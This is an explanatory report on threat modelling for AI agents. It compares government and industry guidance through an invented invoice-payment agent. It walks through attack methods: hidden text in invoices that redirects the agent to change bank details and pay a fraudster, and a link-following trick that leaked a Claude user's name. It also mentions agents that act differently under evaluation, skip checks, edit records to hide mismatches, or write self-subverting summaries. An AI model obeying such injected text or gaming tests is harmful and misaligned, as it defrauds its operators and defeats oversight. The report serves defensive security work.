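The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) describes agents as posing many of the same risks as their underlying models, plus others that come from their additional capabilities. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Public Comment Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) gives malicious add-ons as an example of an added risk. It reports that in February the security company Koi.ai examined about 10,700 skills on ClawHub, a marketplace for agent add-ons, and found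 that 824 of them, or 7.7%, were malicious. This figure doesn't measure how often the malicious skills were downloaded.

FDD calls these skills backdoors in the agents themselves, but CAISI means something different by a backdoored model. A company can avoid malicious skills by vetting add-ons before installing them, but that would do nothing about a hidden trigger inside the model. A threat model should therefore list the two separately.

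Researchers at Princeton argued that critical infrastructure needs agents that work correctly 99.9% to 99.999% of the time. The invoice agent isn't critical infrastructure, but it handles about 10,000 invoices in a year of 250 working days. It would get about ten invoices wrong a year at 99.9%, and one every ten years at 99.999%. Showing even 99.9% reliability with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 test invoices in a row without an error.

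### Existing practice or new rules

According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, the most common position was that NIST should add agent-specific supplements to its existing frameworks instead of creating a separate one. Amazon, Microsoft and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group, took this view. Cybersecurity Dive quotes TechNet, an industry association, as saying practical guidance aligned with existing frameworks would help companies deploy agents securely and at scale. CCIA (2026), which represents computer and communications companies, says blanket rules could hold back useful agents without meaningfully improving security, because people use agents in such different ways.

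Other comments identify places where existing practice doesn't fit:

- **Identity.** Respondents regarded NIST's digital identity guidelines as a good foundation but incomplete for agents.
- **Logging.** CSET, Splunk and Partnership on AI warned that standards for recording what agents do are underdeveloped.
- **Incidents.** Anthropic and Microsoft argued that US federal incident definitions don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm.

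Microsoft and CSET appear on both sides, so the disagreement is mostly about how much to adapt. The official analysis, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), similarly reports wide agreement that agents present novel threats and that basic security principles still apply but need adapting.

CCIA and the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with AI risk, disagree more sharply about what slows adoption. CCIA worries about heavy regulation, while the institute expects people and businesses to adopt agents more readily once developers have dealt with deeper security problems. Riggs and colleagues report that respondents widely saw security concerns as a barrier to adoption, which supports the institute's point but doesn't show that binding rules would remove those concerns.

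Trade associations asked for voluntary guidance. Wallsten and Oh Lam doubt it would stay voluntary in practice, because courts may use a NIST standard to judge negligence, and government buyers and insurers may require it. They also warn that if NIST adopts one company's design for agent identity, every competitor will have to build around it. ACT, an association of app developers, fears that guidance written with the largest companies in mind could shut out small ones.

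#### Incidents without an intruder

The complaint about incident definitions matters to the invented company. If its agent uses its own valid key to pay a false invoice, nobody has broken in, so a response plan triggered by "unauthorised access" may never be activated.

NIST has started to address this. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a meeting of more than 400 people in May and lists an update of NIST's incident response guidelines as future work. In October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that breach its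 operator's limits without direction from the operator or an attacker.

Under that definition, an agent could cause a control incident by rewriting supplier records to reduce mismatches, but not by rewriting them because of a fraudster's email. When the company first discovers the loss, it will seldom know which happened. Any wrong payment or unexplained change to a record should therefore trigger its response plan. The company should suspend the agent's key, preserve the prompts and logs, and classify the incident later.

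### NIST's work on standards, identity and attacks

NIST's newer documents use "SI", for "super intelligence", where older ones used "AI". The term also covers ordinary office agents, so someone who searches only for "AI agents" may miss current guidance.

NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, released on 17 February 2026, describes a programme of industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST promises voluntary guidelines in *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). The programme coordinates other work and has no threat list of its own.

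The identity project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) is more specific. Its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposes applying existing identity standards to agents inside companies. It identifies five areas of interest: telling agents from people, authorising agents, linking them to the users they act for, logging their actions, and tracking where their data came from.

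One of their questions points to a threat missing from the invoice agent's list. An agent may combine pieces of information into something its user has no right to see. Suppose a junior clerk is allowed to look up any single purchase order but not the company's total spending with each supplier. The agent could add up 400 orders and give the clerk the totals, even though every lookup was permitted. The company could prevent this by giving the agent a tool that returns only the order matching the current invoice.

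The project's first phase excludes outside agents from untrusted sources. If the invented company later lets suppliers' agents submit invoices, this work will help it manage its own agents but won't help it decide which of the suppliers' agents to trust.

The project was still at an early stage in late 2026. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* lists its status as "Soliciting Comments". A summary of earlier comments is available, and NCCoE reviews new ones on a rolling basis. It plans to produce a practice guide with worked examples. NIST has also published blog posts on the subject, including Fisher's *Back to the Future* (2026) in August and Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) in October.

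On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that focuses on agents and has a new index of attacks on them. It classifies attacks by type of machine learning, by stage of the system's life, and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The public can comment until 18 December, so anyone who cites an entry before the final version is out should note that it comes from the draft.

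The draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), is not fully independent of OWASP's work. One of its five authors, Apostol Vassilev, also reviewed OWASP's agentic top ten, so any category the two lists share may partly reflect his judgement.

### Joint guidance from six agencies

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced guidance on AI agents, written jointly with the NSA and the national cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) divides the risks into five categories.

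| Category | What can go wrong | In the invoice system |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has too much access, or someone steals or fakes its identity | The payment key also allows refunds |
| Design and configuration | The initial setup is insecure, or permissions go unchecked after start-up | The payment system checks the key each morning and accepts it all day, even after a clerk cancels it |
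| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal harmfully, deceives people or obeys an attacker | The agent edits records to reduce mismatches |
| Structural | Connections between agents, tools and outside services spread a fault | The checking agent's false alarm holds up 30 payments |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace or explain an action | The logs don't show which email led to a payment |

The categories overlap. A compromised outside component, for example, fits both design and structural risks. The categories therefore work better as headings for a discussion with managers than as codes for counting incidents.

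One of the agencies' scenarios closely resembles the invoice system. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, gains the agent's permissions, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because every action is recorded under the trusted agent's identity, so the organisation is slow to notice.

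That last detail shows a weakness in relying on logs. The invented company's records could help it reconstruct a fraud, but only after someone suspects one. Each month, the company could compare its payments with statements from its suppliers, which it would request using contact details that the agent can't edit. If a statement showed that a supplier hadn't received its €1,450, the company would discover a theft that the payment log records as normal.

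The agencies recommend managing agents within existing security frameworks, because agents are still software running on computers and networks. They give dozens of recommendations, including deploying agents in stages, checking authorisation at every request, and having people rather than the agent decide which actions need approval. They also suggest System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding dangers in the interactions between a system's parts. Part of STPA is considering what happens when a necessary signal is missing or late, which could have revealed that the invoice application treats a missing response from the checking agent as approval.

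The agencies suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, but agents that share a model or a source of information may make the same mistake. The guidance also doesn't rank its recommendations or report tests of them, so a small company would struggle to decide where to start. Its disclaimer describes the material as general and not legal advice.

### Where the documents agree

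The table compares the three government documents that discuss threats to agents in most detail.

| Threat | CAISI's request | NIST's identity paper | Six agencies' guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Excessive permissions | Only through a remedy, least privilege | Yes | Yes |
| Poisoned training data | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harm from an uncompromised model | Yes | No | Yes |
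| Stolen or false identity | Set aside as a general software risk | Yes | Yes |
| Untraceable actions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Backdoor deliberately placed in a model | Yes | No | Not by name |
| Combined data that the user may not see | No | Yes | No |
| Cascading failures | No | No | Yes |
| Different behaviour during tests | No | No | Yes |
| **Categories used** | Three of its own | Areas of identity management | Five of its own |

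Only prompt injection appears as a threat in all three documents. The request and the identity paper each had a narrow purpose, so officials may consider a threat important even if it is missing from them.

None of the three adopts OWASP's categories, but the six agencies recommend OWASP's work for threat modelling, along with MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. They also warn that existing lists may miss threats unique to agents, but there they cite OWASP's list for language models. They include the agentic top ten only among further resources. The invented company can therefore keep its ASI codes and add the government categories in another column.

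### Changes to the invoice agent's threat model

The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This advice comes before any list of threats and makes the biggest change to the result. The invoice agent handles bank details and sends money without anyone's approval, so a company that followed the advice would not deploy it in its present form.

Singapore's framework is easier to reconcile with the current design, because the €2,000 limit fits the framework's "agent operates, human approves" arrangement. But fitting a recognised arrangement doesn't show that the limit is low enough.

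A cautious company could let the agent read invoices and prepare payments but not send them. With 30 minutes a day, the clerk couldn't check all 40 daily payments carefully. But if the order, the warehouse count and the account on file all matched for 32 of them, ordinary software could pay those, and the clerk would have nearly four minutes for each of the other eight.

The guidance also adds two threats. One is that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated, so the invoice agent could pass obvious tests and still fail on real invoices. To check for this, the company could mix unmarked test invoices with realistic suppliers and amounts into the normal mail, and have the payment system intercept any payment to the test accounts.

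The other threat is that a misleading description can lead an agent to choose a tool even if it contains no hidden instruction, because agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. If the company offered its agent two currency converters, the agent might prefer the one described as "the most accurate and trusted", regardless of its quality. The agencies recommend a standard format for tool descriptions, without persuasive language. The company could also install just one converter for the invoice agent and write the description itself.

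## Deciding which categories are new and which repeat prompt injection

The invoice agent's threat model now draws on so many lists that one hostile email can appear in it under a dozen names. If the reviewer keeps every name, the team will examine the same danger repeatedly, but merging too many may remove a threat that needs its own defence. Specialists disagree about how much of these lists is new, and their arguments suggest a way to decide which names to keep.

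### The case that agents bring new threats

OWASP's leads argue in the launch post for the agentic top ten that the nature of security changed once AI began to take actions. Microsoft observes that the failures on that list are bad outcomes and rarely bad output. For example, if the invoice agent accepts a false account number, it may send money to that account, save the number in its notes and send more next month.

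Poisoned tool descriptions are the best evidence for this view because a scan for malicious code would miss them. Microsoft calls this kind of supply chain attack a novel failure mode because it was not possible before agents began reading tool descriptions from outside registries.

### The case that the problems are old

Some agent failures come from security problems that predate large language models by decades. In Hardy's confused deputy example, a compiler overwrote Tymshare's billing file. The Amazon Q attacker used an access token with the wrong permissions, and Replit's agent could delete live data because development and production shared a database. Microsoft lists inter-agent trust escalation among its seven new failure modes but acknowledges that it mirrors the confused deputy, with natural language in place of system calls.

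OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) presents the problem as one of authorisation. A valid credential may let an agent into a system, but it doesn't establish what the agent is allowed to do there. Security teams therefore have to verify who the agent is acting for and limit it to permitted tasks.

Ordinary controls still work after an attacker has fooled the model, which supports this view. A payment system can refuse an unknown account number however persuasive the email was. But Auth0's *Why Your AI Agents Need an Identity Layer* (2026) overstates the case by calling an identity layer the best way to stop goal hijacking and tool misuse. Auth0 sells identity software, and an agent can pay a false invoice even when the payment system has correctly identified the agent and the agent has permission to pay.

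### The case that most entries repeat prompt injection

The first version of OWASP's guide contained 15 threats. The technology news site InfoQ, quoted in Briefly's *OWASP Flags Tool Misuse as Critical Threat for Agentic AI*, objected that most of them also exist in chatbots and other systems built on language models. This objection is broader than saying that the threats repeat prompt injection, since chatbots have other weaknesses too. InfoQ treated tool misuse as the major new threat.

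In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) makes the narrower argument that attacks on many products exploit the same failure to separate instructions from data. He lists 14 cases of the resulting data theft flaw between April 2023 and February 2025, in products including ChatGPT, Google Bard and Slack. Three more, including EchoLeak and the GitHub MCP exploit, followed within weeks of each other in 2025. The vendors fixed nearly all of these promptly, usually by closing the route data could leave by.

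A new category name doesn't help a developer if an agent from 2025 has the same flaw as a chatbot from 2023 and needs the same repair. TechRepublic describes how goal hijacking can lead to tool misuse, then to cascading failures, and finally to people trusting the agent too much. OWASP's top ten lists these as four entries, but in such a case they would be stages of one attack.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

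If so many attacks share a cause, a developer may not need a long list of them. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can leak private data to anyone who gets text into its prompt, so Willison advises removing at least one.

The invoice agent has all three, because it reads suppliers' prices, opens strangers' emails and sends replies. The company can't easily remove the first two, so it would have to restrict where the agent sends information. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT similarly limits outgoing network requests, but hostile text can still affect ChatGPT's answers.

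Blocking every route by which an agent can leak data is hard. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes a restriction on the tool that Anthropic's Claude uses to open web pages. The tool could open only addresses that the user had entered, that a search had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and got Claude to spell out its user's name by following them. The attack also extracted the user's home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

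The trifecta also covers only data theft, as Willison (2025) acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers*. Even if the company blocked all outgoing email, a hidden instruction could still make the agent pay a fraudster.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers that case. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta recommends that an agent have no more than two of these properties in one session:

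- It can process untrustworthy input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should work only with human approval or another reliable check, so the invoice agent could no longer pay bills below €2,000 on its own. The company could comply by reading the email and making the payment in separate sessions, with ordinary software checking the figures that pass between them.

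Adding a person's approval may be the weakest way to comply. Willison reports a test in which 1,053 paid developers approved or refused commands from Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code. One request in each session was clearly dangerous, and only 13.6% of the developers refused it. Claude Code's auto mode, which asks for approval less often, would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. A clerk who checks eight payments a day might do better than a developer interrupted every few minutes, but the company shouldn't assume so.

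The table compares what the two rules cover in the invoice system.

| Problem | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text makes the agent email prices to a stranger | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden text makes the agent pay a fraudster | No | Yes |
| A thief uses the agent's key | No | No |
| The agent misreads €19 as €1,900 | No | No |
| The logs don't show which email led to a payment | No | No |

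Meta warns that its rule doesn't deal with agents' mistakes or excessive privileges and doesn't replace least privilege. Both rules are good for quickly checking a design before anyone has written a threat model. They can't replace the longer list, because they don't cover three of these five problems.

### Counting the overlaps

OWASP's guide notes that ten of its 17 threats relate to entries in OWASP's 2025 list for language models. Readers can use these notes to test the claim that the guide's threats are mostly old.

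| Threat in the guide | Related entries in the 2025 list for language models |
|---|---|
| T1 Memory poisoning | Data and model poisoning; vector and embedding weaknesses |
| T2 Tool misuse | Excessive agency; supply chain; vector and embedding weaknesses |
| T3 Privilege compromise | Excessive agency |
| T4 Resource overload | Unbounded consumption |
| T5 Cascading hallucinations | Misinformation |
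| T6 Goal manipulation | Prompt injection |
| T11 Unexpected code execution | Prompt injection; improper output handling |
| T12 Communication poisoning | Data and model poisoning; vector and embedding weaknesses |
| T13 Rogue agents | Excessive agency |
| T17 Supply chain compromise | Supply chain |

Without T16 and T17, which OWASP added in version 1.1, the count is nine of 15. That supports InfoQ's remark that most of the original threats weren't specific to agents. It offers much less support for the idea that they repeat prompt injection, which OWASP connects to only two of the ten. OWASP also argues in each case that agents make the older risk worse or different. For example, an attacker can keep changing an agent's memory while it works, but poisoned training data stays the same after training.

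The other seven threats have no stated counterpart in the older list, but for five of them OWASP gives an example that begins with prompt injection.

| Threat | OWASP's example with prompt injection | What can cause it without prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| T7 Misaligned behaviour | An assistant sends out data while giving its user a correct email summary | The agent skips a check to finish sooner |
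| T8 Untraceability | A logging agent deletes records of fraud | The application never saved the full prompt |
| T9 Identity spoofing | An assistant corrupts customer records in its user's name | A thief copies the agent's key |
| T10 Overwhelmed reviewers | An agent sends reviewers thousands of minor requests | The company has too few clerks |
| T14 Attacks on delegation | None | Each agent assumes that another has approved a request |
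| T15 Human manipulation | An assistant replaces a supplier's bank details | An attacker alters the data behind the assistant's answer |
| T16 Protocol abuse | None by name, though a forged server reply works in much the same way | The software doesn't check that the user consented |

In the full guide, nine of the 17 threats (T1, T2, T6 to T11, and T15) have at least one example that OWASP attributes to prompt injection. In the top ten, six of the ten do. Prompt injection is therefore a common way for these attacks to start, but the last column shows that stopping it would not remove the categories.

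Separating prompt injection from other threats may soon matter in practice. Willison reports that Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code in auto mode with 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. All 720 injection attempts against three Claude models failed. If models resisted every such attempt, goal manipulation would nearly disappear from the invoice agent's list of threats, but the company using the agent would still have to deal with a stolen key, an incomplete log, a flooded mailbox and a tired clerk.

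Willison also describes an attack that might still work. A software package's instructions tell the agent to download files before running the tests, and the program that downloads them steals data. The instruction looks like ordinary setup, so a model that refused it would also refuse a lot of legitimate work. Checking where packages come from would help more than better detection of prompt injection.

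Misaligned behaviour also has its own cause. Willison, in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, discusses an OpenAI report about compaction, in which an agent running out of room in its prompt summarises its earlier work. OpenAI found that some models in training wrote text into these summaries that subverted their own later behaviour. Willison calls these self-generated prompt injections. A filter on outsiders' text would not have stopped them, because the models wrote the text themselves.

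### A model as component or actor

OWASP's 2026 list for language models handles the overlap by distinguishing a model used as a component from one that is an actor. According to Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026*, teams should also use the agentic top ten once a model has tools, lasting memory and permission to take actions. Invicti notes that the entry on excessive agency now refers readers to the agentic list for such cases.

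If the invented company used a model only to copy figures from an invoice into a form for a clerk, the model would be a component. The same model is an actor when it holds the payment key and keeps notes on suppliers. Threats to the component mostly concern what it reads and writes, while threats to the actor also concern how it uses its authority and what it carries over to the next invoice.

Some systems fall between the two. Suppose a model only extracts account numbers and amounts from invoices, and ordinary software pays whatever the model extracts. The model has no tools or memory, but a hidden instruction in an invoice could still send €1,800 to a fraudster. The reviewer should also ask whether anything checks the model's output before it takes effect. Respan, an AI software vendor, notes that many real incidents fall on the border between the two lists and that OWASP advises reading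 both.

A threat model that cites OWASP codes should give the year with every code, because the numbering has changed. In the order given by SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, only the first two entries, prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure, kept their 2025 positions. LLM06 used to mean excessive agency and now means unbounded consumption. The agent guide still uses the 2025 numbers.

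### Why OWASP files the same incident in two places

OWASP's guide lists Amazon Q and Replit under supply chain, but its launch post lists them under tool misuse and rogue agents. Yet the same post described the guide as "synchronised" with the top ten.

Both labels for Amazon Q are defensible, since one describes how the attacker got in, through the supplier's build system, and the other describes the attacker's attempt to make an agent misuse its tools. The supply chain label for Replit is harder to defend because the incident involved no compromised supplier.

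The guide also includes T17, a supply chain entry, although it still contains an earlier statement that supply chain threats need no new entry. These threats have no new kind of cause, so a separate entry makes sense only if new work for the reviewer is enough to justify one. Reviewers now have to read tool descriptions as well as scan code.

The guide has a similar problem with flooding, which it splits across three categories. It puts an attacker making many agents work at once under resource overload (T4), rogue agents sending too many requests under T13, and a person swamping a group of agents with urgent tasks under T14. OWASP separates these attacks by who sends the requests, but limits on the work each agent accepts would help against all three.

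### One attack with twenty labels

To see how much the categories repeat one another, the reviewer can follow one attack through all the lists:

1. A fraudster, writing as a known supplier, emails an invoice for €1,800. Hidden text in the attachment tells the agent to update the supplier's bank account first.
2. The agent treats the update as part of processing the invoice.
3. It enters the fraudster's account number in the supplier's record, which it has permission to edit.
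4. The checking agent compares the invoice with the altered record and reports a match.
5. The agent orders the payment. The amount is below €2,000, so the company pays without asking a clerk.

This attack has 20 labels across nine lists from earlier sections: STRIDE, the first version of MAESTRO, OWASP's guide and its two top-ten lists, Microsoft's taxonomy, Google's two risks, CAISI's three classes, and the six agencies' categories. Another reviewer might add or drop a few labels.

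| What went wrong | Labels | Count | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone posed as a supplier | Spoofing (STRIDE) | 1 | Phone the supplier on a known number before changing bank details |
| Hidden text redirected the agent | T6; ASI01; prompt injection (OWASP's list for language models); cross-domain prompt injection and goal hijacking (Microsoft); agent goal manipulation (MAESTRO); adversarial attacks (CAISI); behaviour (six agencies) | 8 | Read the email in a separate model run that can pass on only a few checked fields |
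| The agent did harm with permitted tools | T2; ASI02; tampering (STRIDE); agent tool misuse (MAESTRO); rogue actions (Google) | 5 | Pay only when the purchase order and delivery record match |
| The agent had a power it didn't need | T3; ASI03; excessive agency (OWASP's list for language models and Microsoft); elevation of privilege (STRIDE); privilege (six agencies) | 6 | Remove its permission to edit bank accounts |

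The 20 labels lead to only four controls. Removing the permission to edit bank accounts would stop this theft even if the agent obeyed the email, provided that the application takes the account number from the supplier's record. A team that set its budget by counting labels might instead spend most of its money on detecting prompt injection, because eight labels describe the hidden text.

More labels can also make the right control harder to find. In OWASP's guide, T2, T3 and T6 lead to three of its six playbooks, which together contain 52 recommended measures. Several of these measures address other problems, such as excessive use of computing power. The measure that best fits this attack is explicit user approval for tools with financial functions.

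If the fraudster asked for €2,600 instead, a clerk would have to approve the payment and might trust the agent's summary. Human manipulation (T15) and misplaced trust (ASI09) would then apply. These labels would be useful because they would lead to a fifth control, an approval screen that shows the new account number beside the one used for the supplier's last payment.

### A rule for merging entries

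The three views of novelty sort threats by different properties. Willison groups attacks by cause. People who see an old access-control problem look at which controls work. Microsoft's argument about tool descriptions concerns an attack that existing tests would miss. A threat model needs all three kinds of information, which suggests keeping a category separate when it has its own cause, control or test.

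A threat has its own cause if it would remain after the company removed the cause of the threat it is compared with. It has its own control if some measure works against it but not against the other threat. It has its own test if a system could pass the test for one and fail the test for the other.

| Entries | What is separate | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Goal hijacking and prompt injection | Nothing: hostile text causes both, and the same limits and test emails apply | Merge |
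| Flooding under T4, T13 and T14 | Nothing important: quotas and one load test cover all three | Merge |
| Misleading tool descriptions (T16) and compromised components (T17) | Nothing: someone has to check the component and its description, then fix the version | Merge |
| Memory poisoning and prompt injection | Control: restrict what the agent can save. Test: look for effects in a later session | Keep both |
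| Tool misuse and prompt injection | Cause: an honest misreading. Control: compare each payment with its order | Keep both |
| False delivery quantities and prompt injection | Cause: a false fact with no instruction. Control: use the warehouse's own count | Keep both |
| Untraceability and any attack it hides | Cause: incomplete logs. Test: try to reconstruct an old payment | Keep both |

After these merges, little of T16 remains for the invoice agent. T12 (forged messages between agents) can include forged replies from a tool server, and T3 (badly managed permissions) can include a consent step that software can skip. A company that builds its own MCP servers might still keep T16 as a heading because the same developers would fix all of these problems.

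A category needs only one of the three properties to count as new. If it needed all three, memory poisoning would be classed as prompt injection because hostile text so often causes it. The team might then test whether the agent follows instructions in an email but never check what it saved. The drawback of requiring only one is that an imaginative reviewer can find a separate cause for almost anything. White text in a PDF and a comment in a purchase order are different entry points, but if the same control stops both, the reviewer can list them as two test cases under one threat.

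Merging categories shouldn't erase details that matter after an attack, such as whether the email changed the agent's goal or only one action. The merged entry can record both possibilities and include the codes T6 and ASI01 for auditors who use OWASP's lists.
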